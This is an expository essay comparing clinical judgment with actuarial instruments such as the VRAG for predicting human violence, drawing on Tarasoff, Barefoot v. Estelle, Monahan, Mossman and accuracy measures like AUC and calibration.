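# Can statistical models judge human dangerousness as well as clinicians?

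## The question and the terms it needs

Violence risk assessment means judging how likely a particular person is to hurt someone. Psychiatrists, psychologists, judges, parole boards and police officers all do it, some after hours of interviews and some in a few minutes. They can make the judgment in their heads, or enter facts about the person into a fixed formula that produces a score. Psychologists have argued for more than eighty years about which way works better, and about whether anyone can judge a person by formula at all.

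*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1976, shows the kind of decision at stake. Tatiana Tarasoff's parents gave the following account in their lawsuit. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to take no further steps to detain him. Poddar killed Tarasoff on October 27.

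The officers needed to know how likely Poddar was to attack Tarasoff once she was back, if they let him go. They checked whether he was rational, and they may well have been right that he was, but a rational man can carry out a plan to kill. Knowing whether he meant what he had told Moore would have been more useful, but still not enough, because people drop their plans or never get the chance to act on them.

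Intent and dangerousness are separate things to judge. Intent is a person's present aim or plan. Dangerousness is the probability that a person will commit a given kind of violence, in a given setting, within a given time. A man who has no plan to hurt anyone can still be dangerous if he drinks every weekend and fights when he drinks. Another man can sincerely intend to kill someone but never attempt it. A threat is evidence of intent, and intent is evidence of dangerousness, but neither is conclusive.

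California's commitment law distinguishes between making a threat and being dangerous. Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5300* gives the grounds on which a hospital may hold a patient for up to 180 days after an initial 14 days of intensive treatment. One ground requires that the patient attempted, inflicted or seriously threatened substantial physical harm while in custody, and also that they present "a demonstrated danger" of inflicting such harm because of a mental disorder. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, the hospital may show this danger using the patient's present mental condition, judged in light of their behavior over the six years before the threat.

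### Decisions that rest on the judgment

Civil commitment, the detention of people in hospital without a criminal conviction, can also be short. CAMFT, an association of California therapists, tells its members how to seek a 72-hour hold on a patient who is a danger to themselves or others. In the United Kingdom, the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) will require clinicians to weigh the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm" before detaining anyone, which makes probability an explicit part of the legal test. The clause is not yet in force, and Camden Council's *Mental Health Act 2025* advises practitioners not to expect substantial changes before 2027 and to keep working under the 1983 Act until then.

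Criminal courts make the same kind of judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 3142* (2011), a federal judge deciding on bail must consider whether release would endanger "the safety of any other person or the community". Parole boards consider much the same question about prisoners seeking early release. Judgments of dangerousness can also play a part in death sentences. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) describes *Coble v. Texas*, in which a psychiatrist judged the defendant a high risk without having met him for 18 years, and the death sentence stood.

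Therapists may also have to decide whether to warn someone about a patient. In *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, for instance by warning them or calling the police. The therapists had objected that nobody can predict violence well enough to carry such a duty. The court accepted that prediction was difficult but imposed the duty anyway, because of the consequences of each kind of mistake. It had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. But a warning harms the patient far less than confinement does, and the judges thought some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. California's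 legislature later narrowed the duty, citing the unpredictability of violence, as the Daily Journal recounts. The court's reasoning still applies well beyond California, since a probability of violence that justifies a warning may not justify confinement.

### Collecting information and combining it

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl separated collecting information about a person from combining it into a prediction, two steps that people tend to run together. Information can come from anywhere, including interviews, tests, police files and a nurse's notes. But Meehl argued, as Viljoen and colleagues summarize it, that there are only two ways to combine it. Statistical prediction, which many writers call "mechanical" or "actuarial", uses an explicit rule, such as an equation or a table, so the same inputs always give the same output. In clinical judgment, a person combines the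 information informally in their head, without a fixed rule.

*People v. Superior Court (Dodson)*, a 1983 California case, contains a clear example of clinical judgment. A detained patient had threatened the life of the ward chief, and the hospital wanted to keep him for 180 days. In a statement, the clinician listed observations of the patient, an "impression of his demeanor" and the threat as grounds for believing that he was a serious danger to others, but gave no rule for how much each item should count.

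A second clinician could have made a statistical prediction from the same material by rating their impression of the patient's demeanor from 0 to 3, adding a point for the threat and one for each earlier assault, and looking up how often patients with that total had gone on to hurt someone. Conversely, a psychologist who thinks over a patient's scores on five standardized tests and reaches a conclusion is using clinical judgment, even though the evidence is numerical.

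In Meehl's sense, "clinical" judgment means weighing the information in one's head, whatever one's profession. A judge who reads a file and sets bail is using clinical judgment, while a psychiatrist who adds up a checklist is using a statistical method. A formula can still use what a clinician notices, such as a tremor in the voice or a look of contempt, if the clinician records it as a rating. This answers the common complaint that a formula cannot notice such things itself. The remaining dispute is over whether a person or a formula should weigh the information once it has been collected, which was the question in Meehl's own review of the studies then available.

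Many hospitals and courts now use an intermediate method called structured professional judgment, in which an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then uses discretion to reach the final rating. Viljoen and colleagues contrast it with actuarial tools, in which a predetermined formula produces the total, and with unstructured judgment, in which the assessor also chooses which factors to consider. Structured professional judgment standardizes what information is collected, but its last step is still clinical by Meehl's test because a person combines that information.

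### Grasping reasons, or getting it right

Predicting an act means saying beforehand that it will probably happen, while explaining it means saying why it happened. A person can do either without the other. For example, someone might predict an assault from a count of past assaults without being able to explain it. Explaining an act is easy once the outcome is known. After Poddar killed Tarasoff in October 1969, anyone could give a coherent account of why he did it. If he had kept his promise to the police, anyone could have explained that just as coherently.

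Understanding here means knowing the reasons and causes behind a particular person's conduct well enough to explain it and say what would change it. The classic argument that judging dangerousness requires such understanding comes from the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport's 1939 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Psychologist's Frame of Reference* (Allport, 1940). Allport imagined a prisoner, John Brown, who is up for parole. Of the men with a history like John's, 72% make good, and many people would conclude that John has a 72% chance of doing so. Allport called this an obvious error because the figure describes the group and "tells us nothing about John." He argued that someone who knew John well enough would say that he was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. If determinism is true, Allport added, John's chances are really either zero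 or 100%, because the causes of what he will do already exist in his attitudes, in what his past means to him and in his surroundings.

For Allport, knowing John well enough means knowing what matters to him. Observers who do not understand a person's values will interpret his behavior in terms of their own. Allport gave the example of a psychologist who believes that learning consists of mechanical connections, and so sees them in a learner who was simply after something he wanted. Similarly, the same threat, made to a therapist, might be a plan or a plea for someone to step in, and on Allport's view the therapist can tell which only by understanding the speaker's own concerns.

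Allport still took evidence seriously. He allowed that actuarial predictions have their uses. He told clinicians to check their judgments rigorously, since nobody knew how valid most of them were, and to spell out how they reached the ones that came true. He even suggested that psychologists study how statesmen, lawyers and head waiters forecast behavior, because he thought they did it better. His case for understanding therefore rests partly on the expectation that it will predict better, which can be tested. The argument from determinism is no substitute for that test. It shows that a perfectly informed observer would beat the 72%, but a psychiatrist with an hour and a case file may be nothing like that observer.

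Psychologists often describe this dispute with two terms that Allport popularized, "nomothetic" for the study of general laws or traits across people and "idiographic" for the study of one person. According to the magazine The Psychologist, Allport meant the two approaches to complement each other but never developed the individual one. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, observe that the debate has never been fully resolved and that researchers keep conflating the two terms with other ideas. The philosopher Thornton would keep understanding as an aim but drop the notion of a special, individualized kind of judgment. In Thornton's view, clinicians make sense of a patient by fitting events into a narrative, and narrative judgment is itself general, which makes understanding somewhat less mysterious.

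The opposing position is that only accuracy counts, so understanding a patient matters only if it improves predictions. On this view, a patient detained for no good reason loses the same months whether or not the psychiatrist understood him, and a victim is just as dead whether or not staff understood the killer's motives. Clinicians can also feel they understand a patient and be wrong, so the only way to find out whether a method works is to record its predictions, wait, and count how many were right. In 1998 Vernon Quinsey and colleagues took a strong form of this position, arguing that actuarial methods should completely replace existing practice.

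Advocates of statistical methods and advocates of case studies have long accused each other of exaggerating their methods' merits. In 1941, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's *Notes on the Case-Study and the Unique Case* reported that people with quantitative training distrusted case-study enthusiasts' loose vocabulary and unsupported claims to certainty, while experts in the case method thought the statisticians were just as extravagant.

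### Measuring accuracy on 100 people

Counting needs some care because "accurate" can mean several things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital releases 100 patients and follows all of them for a year. Before release, either a formula or a psychiatrist's hunch has sorted them into three groups. The arithmetic is the same for both methods.

| Rating before release | Patients | Became violent | Did not |
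|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Low | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a population that commits the act in the period considered. Here it is 20%.

Now suppose the hospital flags everyone with a high rating as dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of patients who become violent whom the hospital flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients who do not become violent whom it leaves unflagged, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who become violent, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal here only by coincidence. A potential victim cares about sensitivity because it measures how many of the violent patients the hospital catches. A patient facing detention has more reason to care about positive predictive value, because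 it measures how often a flag is right.

If the hospital also flags the medium group, sensitivity rises to 80%, because the hospital now catches 16 of the 20. But specificity falls to 57.5% and positive predictive value to 32%, so about two of every three flagged patients would have hurt nobody. Only the cutoff has changed, and where to set it depends on what the hospital does with flagged patients, much as the *Tarasoff* judges reasoned about warnings and confinement.

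The percentage of correct predictions is a poor way to judge them. Flagging the high group gets 80 of the 100 patients right (10 violent and 70 not), but so does flagging nobody.

Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on the cutoff, and they usually use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against false alarms at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent was scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Pairing each of the 20 violent patients with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. The violent patient had the higher rating in 976 pairs, and the two had the same rating in 428. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 1,190 out of 1,600, an AUC of about 0.74. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

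But the AUC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the method gave high-rated patients a 50% chance of violence, medium-rated patients 20% and low-rated patients 8%, it would be perfectly calibrated on this group. If it gave them 80%, 50% and 20% instead, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.74, but a court that relied on these figures would expect 41 violent patients when there were 20.

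## How clinicians judge dangerousness and how often they are right

An unstructured assessment usually starts with a conversation. Suppose police bring a man to a psychiatric emergency room because he has threatened his brother. The psychiatrist asks him what happened, what he was thinking when he made the threat, and whether he still wants to hurt anyone. She reads his old chart, which mentions a bar fight six years ago, and phones his sister. After an hour she thinks she knows why he made the threat. He had been drinking, and he wanted his brother to stop mocking him for losing his job. She concludes that he is ashamed rather than dangerous, and sends him home with an appointment.

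The forensic psychiatrist Douglas Mossman writes in *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (2000) that clinicians who work this way rely on intuition, "gut instincts", what they know about the person and anything else that seems relevant. A colleague on the next shift might have worried more about the bar fight, or asked whether the man owned a gun. The psychiatrist's story explains the threat, as Allport would have wanted, but she is also using it as a forecast.

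Clinicians often have no exact instructions about what to predict. In *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, the psychologist John Monahan (1981) described a study of court-ordered psychiatric reports on whether defendants were competent to stand trial and responsible for their acts. In 55% of the reports, the psychiatrist made a prediction of dangerousness that the court had not requested, and 65% of the reports did not address competence. Monahan added that no American state had yet specified how likely violence must be for someone to count as "dangerous to others". Two psychiatrists could therefore agree that a patient had a 30% chance of assaulting someone but disagree about whether to call him dangerous.

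### Where error enters

A true story about a patient can still give a clinician a poor idea of how likely the patient is to be violent. Monahan warned clinicians not to overreact to one sign of violence while overlooking several signs against it. A graphic threat is easier to remember than four quiet years in the same flat. Monahan also warned of illusory correlations, which are mistaken beliefs that two things go together. These beliefs tend to persist, so a psychiatrist who wrongly associates some trait with violence may do so for years.

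Clinicians also neglect base rates. The psychiatrist in the example never asked how many men who threaten a relative go on to attack one. Saleem Shah, quoted by Monahan, argued that if only 10% of a group will become violent and the evidence about an individual is unreliable, the prediction should stay close to 10%. Giving people the statistics does not fully solve the problem. In a parole experiment that Monahan described, participants were more pessimistic about a prisoner with a 35% chance of success than about one with a 55% chance, but no more optimistic about one with a 75% chance than about one with a 55% chance.

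Gathering more information about a patient may not improve predictions either. Bartlett and Green asked psychologists to predict students' grades, first from four facts, such as rank in high school, and then from those four plus 18 others. Monahan reported that every psychologist predicted better with only the four facts but felt more confident with more. Grades are much easier to predict than assaults, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it shows that extra information can make people more confident and less accurate.

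Clinicians' judgments can also be inconsistent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the failures of expert judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, noted that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Their most striking evidence came from Lewis Goldberg, who had 29 clinicians decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then built a formula for each clinician that applied those weights to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Since each formula used only the clinician's own weights, it must have done better because it applied them the same way every time.

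Clinicians disagree with each other about dangerousness, and individual clinicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. In one study that Monahan cited, psychiatrists and psychologists who scored higher on a test of dogmatism were more likely to predict dangerousness in a sample of cases. Whether a patient is detained may therefore depend partly on the temperament of the clinician who assesses them.

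Clinicians would correct some of these errors with practice if they learned how their predictions turned out, but Viljoen and colleagues point out that they seldom find out. The psychiatrist in the example may never hear whether the man beats up his brother. Had she kept him in hospital, she could not have learned what he would have done at home.

### The Baxstrom patients and "one in three"

In 1966 a U.S. Supreme Court ruling forced New York to move patients out of secure hospitals against its own judgment, which gave researchers a rare chance to see what happened to them. The case concerned Johnnie Baxstrom, a prisoner whom the state had moved to Dannemora, a secure hospital for inmates declared mentally ill while serving their sentences. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him there by civil commitment. The Court ruled that this procedure denied him equal protection of the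 laws, and New York had to transfer nearly 1,000 patients like him to ordinary mental hospitals.

The sociologist Henry Steadman and several colleagues followed the Baxstrom patients. In *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), Steadman and Keveles reported where the patients were four years later. About half were in civil mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or back in a hospital for the criminally insane.

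Steadman and Joseph Cocozza then looked more closely at 98 patients in their sample who had returned to the community. Arrest records alone were a poor guide to violence, because many arrests were for things like drunkenness and vagrancy, while some patients who committed assaults were hospitalized instead of arrested. Counting violence that led to either arrest or hospitalization, they found that 14 of the 98 had been violent. Eleven of the 14 were under 50 and had more serious criminal records, but 25 patients who fitted the same description had no recorded violence.

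These patients were mostly middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so their record is weak evidence about a man of 25 who has just committed an assault. The result was still embarrassing for the hospitals, because New York had kept these patients in maximum security and most of them turned out not to need it.

In 1974 Bruce Ennis and Thomas Litwack wrote that clinicians' predictions of dangerousness were "usually wrong" and compared them to "flipping coins in the courtroom", as Viljoen and colleagues recount. In 1981 Monahan reviewed the five studies available and estimated from the best of that research that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one of every three predictions of violence. The estimate covered predictions over several years about institutionalized people who had already been violent and had a diagnosis of mental illness.

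Lawyers and judges often dropped those qualifications and tended to misread the number. "One in three" is a positive predictive value, so it leaves out everyone the clinicians thought safe. In one of the five studies, by Harry Kozol and colleagues, clinicians had judged 49 people violent and 386 not violent. Mossman reports that over five years, 35% of the first group (about 17 people) were violent, which fits Monahan's estimate, compared with 8% of the second group (about 31 people). The people judged violent were therefore more than four times as likely to be violent as the others.

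The clinicians separated more dangerous people from less dangerous ones better than chance would have, so Ennis and Litwack's comparison to a coin flip was wrong for this study. Two of every three people the clinicians flagged did not become violent, but violence was rare in the group as a whole (11%), which keeps the positive predictive value low. The clinicians also missed about 31 of the 48 people who became violent.

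### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Two years after Monahan's review, the "one in three" figure was central to a death penalty case. Texas law required the jury at sentencing to decide whether Thomas Barefoot was likely to be violent again. Prosecutors called two psychiatrists, Holbrook and Grigson, neither of whom had examined him. They described a hypothetical man who resembled Barefoot and asked what he would do. Grigson said he was "100% sure" that such a man would commit more violence. Barefoot's lawyers called no expert to contradict this, and he received a death sentence.

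On appeal, the American Psychiatric Association advised the justices that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness at all, because they could not predict it reliably. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) disagreed, and said that barring such testimony would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel". They gave several reasons:

- The Court had already allowed juries to consider future dangerousness in capital cases. If lay jurors could judge it, the justices saw little sense in excluding psychiatrists, "out of the entire universe of persons who might have an opinion".
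- Judges decide bail and parole boards decide release by predicting conduct. A rule that such predictions are too unreliable for court would call those decisions into question as well.
- The ordinary rules of evidence let jurors hear relevant testimony and decide how much it is worth. The defense can cross-examine the psychiatrist and call its own experts.
- Nobody had claimed that psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time".

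The majority in *Barefoot v. Estelle* quoted Monahan's estimate in a footnote, along with his later view that prediction might sometimes be possible and appropriate. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, relied on the same research and objected that the Court was admitting testimony that is "wrong two times out of three". He could accept such testimony in a lawsuit over money, but not when a life was at stake.

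The majority's first argument is weaker than it looks. It might show that psychiatrists know at least as much as jurors, but prosecutors call a doctor hoping that jurors will think he knows more. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the testimony had made a death sentence more likely. The facts of the trial also give reason to doubt the majority's faith in cross-examination. A psychiatrist testified that a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without examining the patient would be thrown off the hospital's staff "for his arrogance", but Barefoot's jury never heard this because the testimony came at a later hearing.

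Blackmun's figure had the weakness already described, since it counts only the people whom clinicians flagged. Nothing in the case, including the five studies, tested the method that Holbrook and Grigson used. They had no formula and did not know the man, so their testimony lacked the personal understanding that is supposed to justify clinical judgment. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history. Mossman notes that the Court itself later said, in *Heller v. Doe* (1993), that psychiatric predictions of violence by mentally ill people "are inaccurate".

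### A second look at the early studies

By then researchers were starting to think the pessimism had gone too far. Litwack, who had helped start it in 1974, became one of its critics. As Viljoen and colleagues explain, he objected in 2001 that many of the early studies had treated officials' decisions to hold someone as predictions of violence, instead of measuring actual predictions.

A clinician can recommend detaining a patient without predicting that he will be violent. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of killing his wife may well recommend keeping him in hospital. If the patient gets out and kills nobody, a researcher who counts the recommendation as a prediction will record an error, even though the psychiatrist thought he probably would not kill her. The Baxstrom patients raise the same difficulty in an extreme form. They were in secure hospitals because the state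 had put them there and left them, and few people would suppose that a clinician had predicted in 1965 that each of the nearly 1,000 would attack someone if transferred.

Litwack's objection weakens the early evidence against clinicians, but it is not evidence in their favor. The literature is still weak. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 studies of unstructured judgment and found serious methodological limitations in 89% of them.

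In *Clinical judgement in violence risk assessment*, Murray and Thomson take the defense further. They argue that clinicians are trained to manage risk, not to forecast it, so counting later offenses does not measure their skill properly. The argument has some merit, because a psychiatrist who spots a dangerous patient, adjusts his medication and persuades his family to remove the guns may prevent the assault that would have proved her right. But courts and parole boards ask for forecasts, and Grigson gave one. It is fair to judge clinicians who give forecasts by how often they are right.

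In 1994 Mossman reanalyzed the earlier research using a different measure, the AUC, which does not depend on how common violence is. He concluded that clinicians could tell violent from nonviolent patients with "a modest, better-than-chance level of accuracy". In his 2000 article, he applied the same method to the four studies in Monahan's review that had enough data, and compared them with studies that covered shorter periods.

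| Predictions | Follow-up | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cocozza and Steadman | 3–5 years | 0.48 |
| Steadman | 3–5 years | 0.58 |
| Kozol and colleagues | 3–5 years | 0.76 |
| Patuxent, a Maryland institution | 3–5 years | 0.82 |
| Average of these four | 3–5 years | 0.67 |
| Average of medium-term studies | 1–6 months | 0.72 |
| Average of short-term studies | 3–7 days | 0.69 |

At an AUC of 0.67, clinicians correctly rank about two of every three pairs made up of one person who later became violent and one who did not. "Wrong two times out of three" and "right two times out of three" can therefore both describe much the same research, because the first counts people flagged as dangerous and the second counts pairs.

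The average of 0.67 may not describe any actual group of clinicians, because they did no better than chance in the worst study and very well in the best. Mossman also had to assume the shape of the curve to get these figures. Each study recorded only a yes or no for each person, which fixes one point on the curve, so he drew the rest as a standard symmetrical curve. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that the second decimal place means little.

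The best single test from this period avoided most of these problems because the researchers designed it to measure predictions. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, recruited patients in the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital in a large city. They matched 357 patients whom clinicians there had assessed as likely to be violent with patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status who had not raised that concern. They followed both groups in the community for six months, interviewing each patient and someone who knew the patient well, and checking official records. They counted an act as violent if the patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon.

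Within six months, 53% of the patients whom clinicians had thought dangerous were violent, as were 36% of the comparison patients. The difference was statistically significant, but the rate of violence was high even among patients who had not worried the clinicians. In the two groups combined, the clinicians had flagged about 60% of the violent patients and left about 58% of the others unflagged. For a yes-or-no judgment, that gives an AUC of about 0.59.

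That figure probably understates what clinicians can do. Age and sex are among the easiest clues to use, and Lidz and colleagues matched the groups on both to see whether clinicians could add anything to them. Clinicians could, but only modestly. The study also suggests that earlier researchers underestimated clinicians' accuracy because they missed some of the violence. Lidz and colleagues found much more violence than researchers using other methods had, and a researcher who relies on arrests will count a correct prediction as a false alarm whenever the victim does not call the police.

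The clinicians' predictions about women were no better than chance. *Comparing Risk Assessments with Female and Male Civil Psychiatric Patients*, a thesis from Simon Fraser University, reports that male and female psychiatric patients have comparable rates of violence, so a low rate of violence among women does not seem to explain the failure. The clinicians may have been looking for signs they had learned from violent men, although their poor predictions alone cannot show that.

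In these studies, clinicians had some ability to predict who would be violent, more than the critics of the 1970s believed but far less than Grigson claimed. Formulas generally did better than clinicians, including in a 1996 comparison by Gardner and colleagues.

### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have very good intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but when researchers asked them about particular babies, they identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Defenders of clinical judgment could fairly argue that an experienced psychiatrist might have a similar intuition for violence.

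Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about such cases but mostly agreed. They settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs, and the person must have a real opportunity to learn those signs through practice and feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

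Violence partly meets the first condition. Past violence predicts future violence, as Monahan stressed in 1981, and one formula for long-range predictions that Mossman analyzed had an AUC of 0.77, which would be impossible if violence had no regularities. But much also depends on events a clinician cannot observe in an interview, such as whether a patient's wife leaves him or an old drinking friend turns up. The assault a psychiatrist is trying to foresee may depend on a quarrel that has not started, whereas a baby's infection is already in its blood when a nurse notices something wrong.

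Violence assessment mostly fails the second condition. The nurse gets a blood test result soon after her hunch, for every baby she worries about and many she doesn't. The emergency psychiatrist learns of only some outcomes, months late, and disasters are overrepresented because a killing is more likely to make the news than an uneventful year. Twenty years of such feedback may make her more fearful but no better at predicting violence.

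Staff on hospital wards can see within days whether a new patient hits someone, so if lack of feedback were the main obstacle, short-term predictions should be clearly better than long-term ones. In Mossman's averages they are hardly better, at 0.69 against 0.67. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and different kinds of violence, but it gives little support to the idea that seeing outcomes is enough to improve predictions. Someone probably also has to record each prediction and check it against what happened.

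Even evidence that their judgments are poor may not shake clinicians' confidence. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do in combat. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure at the next interview. He called this the "illusion of validity". A psychiatrist who has just spent an hour interviewing a patient is likely to feel the same confidence, whether or not she is right about him.

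Monahan had already suggested a way to state predictions that would let clinicians check them. Instead of calling a patient dangerous, a clinician could give the reasons and then state, for example, that the patient has "a 50 percent probability of committing assault within the next two weeks". Monahan proposed this mainly so that judges, not doctors, would decide how much risk was too much. But a clinician who made a hundred of these 50 percent predictions could also check, after each two-week period ended, whether about half of the patients had assaulted anyone.

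## How a statistical risk score is built, and why simple formulas do well

Monahan wanted clinicians to put a number on each prediction. A statistical instrument bases its number on how often earlier people with the same score became violent. The best-known instrument for violence is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which adds or subtracts a few points for each of twelve facts about a man. Vernon Quinsey, one of its developers, wanted such methods to replace existing practice completely.

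### Building the VRAG

The developers started with men whose later conduct they could look up. In *Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders*, Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1993) studied 618 men who had faced serious criminal charges and spent time in a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. About half had been there for treatment and the rest for an assessment before prison. Over an average of almost seven years after release, 31% of the men were newly charged with or convicted of a violent offense, including sexual offenses.

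The researchers then coded each man's childhood, criminal record, diagnosis and "index offense", meaning the offense that had brought him to the hospital. They used statistical procedures to pick twelve facts that together separated the men who became violent from those who did not. They chose each fact because it helped predict violence, whether or not anyone could explain why it did.

To set the points, the developers used a method that the criminologist Joan Nuffield had devised for parole. For each possible answer to an item, they compared the share of men with that answer who had become violent to the 31% base rate. They added a point for every five percentage points above the base rate and subtracted one for every five below it. Men aged 39 or over at the index offense get −5, which implies that about 6% of them became violent. The largest weight, +12, goes to men who score 35 or more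 on the Psychopathy Checklist, a clinician's rating of traits such as callousness and habitual lying. That weight implies that about 90% of those men became violent.

Some of the weights look perverse because they only compare a man with the other men in the Ontario sample. On the scoring form in the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a man loses two points if his victim died, gains two if the victim had little or no injury, and loses three if he has schizophrenia. A man with schizophrenia may be more dangerous than the average man in the general population and still be less dangerous than the average patient at Penetanguishene.

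The method also ignores overlap between items. Boys with alcoholic fathers may be more likely to grow up in broken homes, so a man can be given points twice for much the same misfortune. A statistician would normally correct for this, but the overlap matters less than one would expect.

### Scoring one man

Suppose a 29-year-old man named Mark hit a stranger with a bottle in a bar. The stranger needed stitches and went home the same night.

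| Item | Mark's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | Parents divorced when he was nine | +3 |
| Problems in elementary school | Two trips to the principal for talking back | +2 |
| Alcohol problems | Alcoholic father; drinks heavily himself; drunk in the bar | +1 |
| Marital status | Once lived with a girlfriend for two years | −2 |
| Earlier nonviolent offenses | Two charges of minor theft | 0 |
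| Failure on bail, probation or parole | Broke probation once | +3 |
| Age at index offense | 29 | −1 |
| Victim's injury | Treated and released | +1 |
| Female victim | No | +1 |
| Personality disorder | No | −2 |
| Schizophrenia | No | +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist | 16 out of 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **+7** |

The developers divided the range of scores into nine bins and recorded the share of men in each bin who had become violent. The table below compares their figures with those from *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014), a later study of 206 men in Switzerland.

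| Bin | Score | Share of Ontario men | Violent within 7 years, Ontario | Violent within 7 years, Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or less | 1.8% | 0% | no men |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 0 to +6 | 18.8% | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | +7 to +13 | 15.5% | 44% | 19% |
| 7 | +14 to +20 | 12.0% | 55% | 32% |
| 8 | +21 to +27 | 4.7% | 76% | 50% |
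| 9 | +28 or more | 1.5% | 100% | 43% |

Mark's +7 puts him at the bottom of bin 6, so the Ontario figure for him is 44%. If he had been 34 when he swung the bottle, he would have lost one more point and dropped into bin 5, where the figure is 35%. The jump comes from cutting a continuous score into bins, as five years of age probably do not make that much difference to how dangerous a man is.

Broader categories hide more of the differences in risk. On the Tennessee form, every score from −7 to +13 counts as "medium", so Mark would get the same label as men in bin 4, whose rate in Ontario was 17%. Assessors using the form must not assign women a category, because research had not shown that the VRAG works for women.

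Nobody has discretion over the formula's total, but people still have to supply the inputs. A licensed professional must make the diagnoses, and someone with training must score the Psychopathy Checklist. The developers revised the VRAG in 2013, again with twelve items. According to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*, the new version requires an interview and takes one to four hours. A hospital that adopts it will not save much of its clinicians' time.

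### The ranking travels better than the percentages

A formula looks more accurate than it is when tested on the people its developers used to build it, because some of the patterns they found occurred in that sample only by chance. A fair test therefore needs a new group. The Zurich researchers copied the original study closely: they studied adult men who had committed violent or sexual offenses, used trained raters who worked from files, and followed the men for seven years.

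The ranking held up, with an AUC of 0.72. Other researchers have tested the VRAG dozens of times, with a similar average AUC.

The Ontario percentages did not match the Zurich results. Only 37 of the 206 Zurich men (18%) became violent, while a court using the Ontario percentages would have expected about 75. In five of the nine bins, the difference from the Ontario rate was too large to attribute to chance. Based on the Zurich results, Mark's estimated risk would have been 19% instead of 44%.

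Some of the Ontario percentages were unreliable from the start. The 100% rate in the top bin was based on about nine men. In Zurich, seven men scored that high, and three of them became violent. Rates for Mark's bin in earlier replications had also varied widely, from 17% to 61%, though some of these studies followed people for one year and others for seven, and some counted charges while others counted only convictions.

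Rossegger and colleagues point out that poor calibration is awkward for an instrument like the VRAG, because turning a score into a probability is supposed to be its main advantage over structured professional judgment. They advise caution with the VRAG's percentages. A hospital that only wants to know which ten patients most need supervision can use the ranking alone, but a judge deciding whether Mark's risk justifies detention also needs the percentages.

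### Three other designs

A cruder forerunner of the VRAG dates from 1928, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons to see who broke the terms of their release. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts, such as type of offense and nationality. He gave a man one point for every category he belonged to in which fewer men than average had violated parole, and all points counted equally. In one group of 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four.

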